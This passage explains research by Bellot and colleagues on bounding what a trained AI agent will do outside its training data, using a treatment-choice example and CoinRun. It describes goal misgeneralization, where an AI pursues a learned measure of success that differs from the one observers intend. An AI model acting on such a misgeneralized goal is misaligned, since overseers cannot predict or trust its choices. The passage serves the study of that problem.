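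The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 (40 successes minus 80, per 100 patients) and 0.8 (100 minus 20). Because the range includes zero, observers can't tell which treatment it will choose. They could if the level were more common in training. For example, if 80 in 100 patients had the level and the success rates were the same, treatment 1 would succeed for at least 80 and treatment 0 for at most 60, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1. If almost no patient had the level, the training data would barely narrow the range, which would run from nearly −1 to nearly 1.

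The calculation assumes that the AI is pursuing the utility that observers see, which is in doubt in goal misgeneralization. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own measure of success. If at least 90 per cent of real successes also count as successes under that measure, the advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how the AI's measure relates to real success, the advantage can be anything from −1 to 1.

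In CoinRun, the learned measure could match the real one on every training level. That doesn't help predict what the agent will do with a coin in the middle of a level, because that never happened in training. Observations from other environments can narrow the range of possible behavior. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten if the AI also knows the effects of its decisions in environments where an experimenter has deliberately set some of the relevant variables, such as the coin's position.
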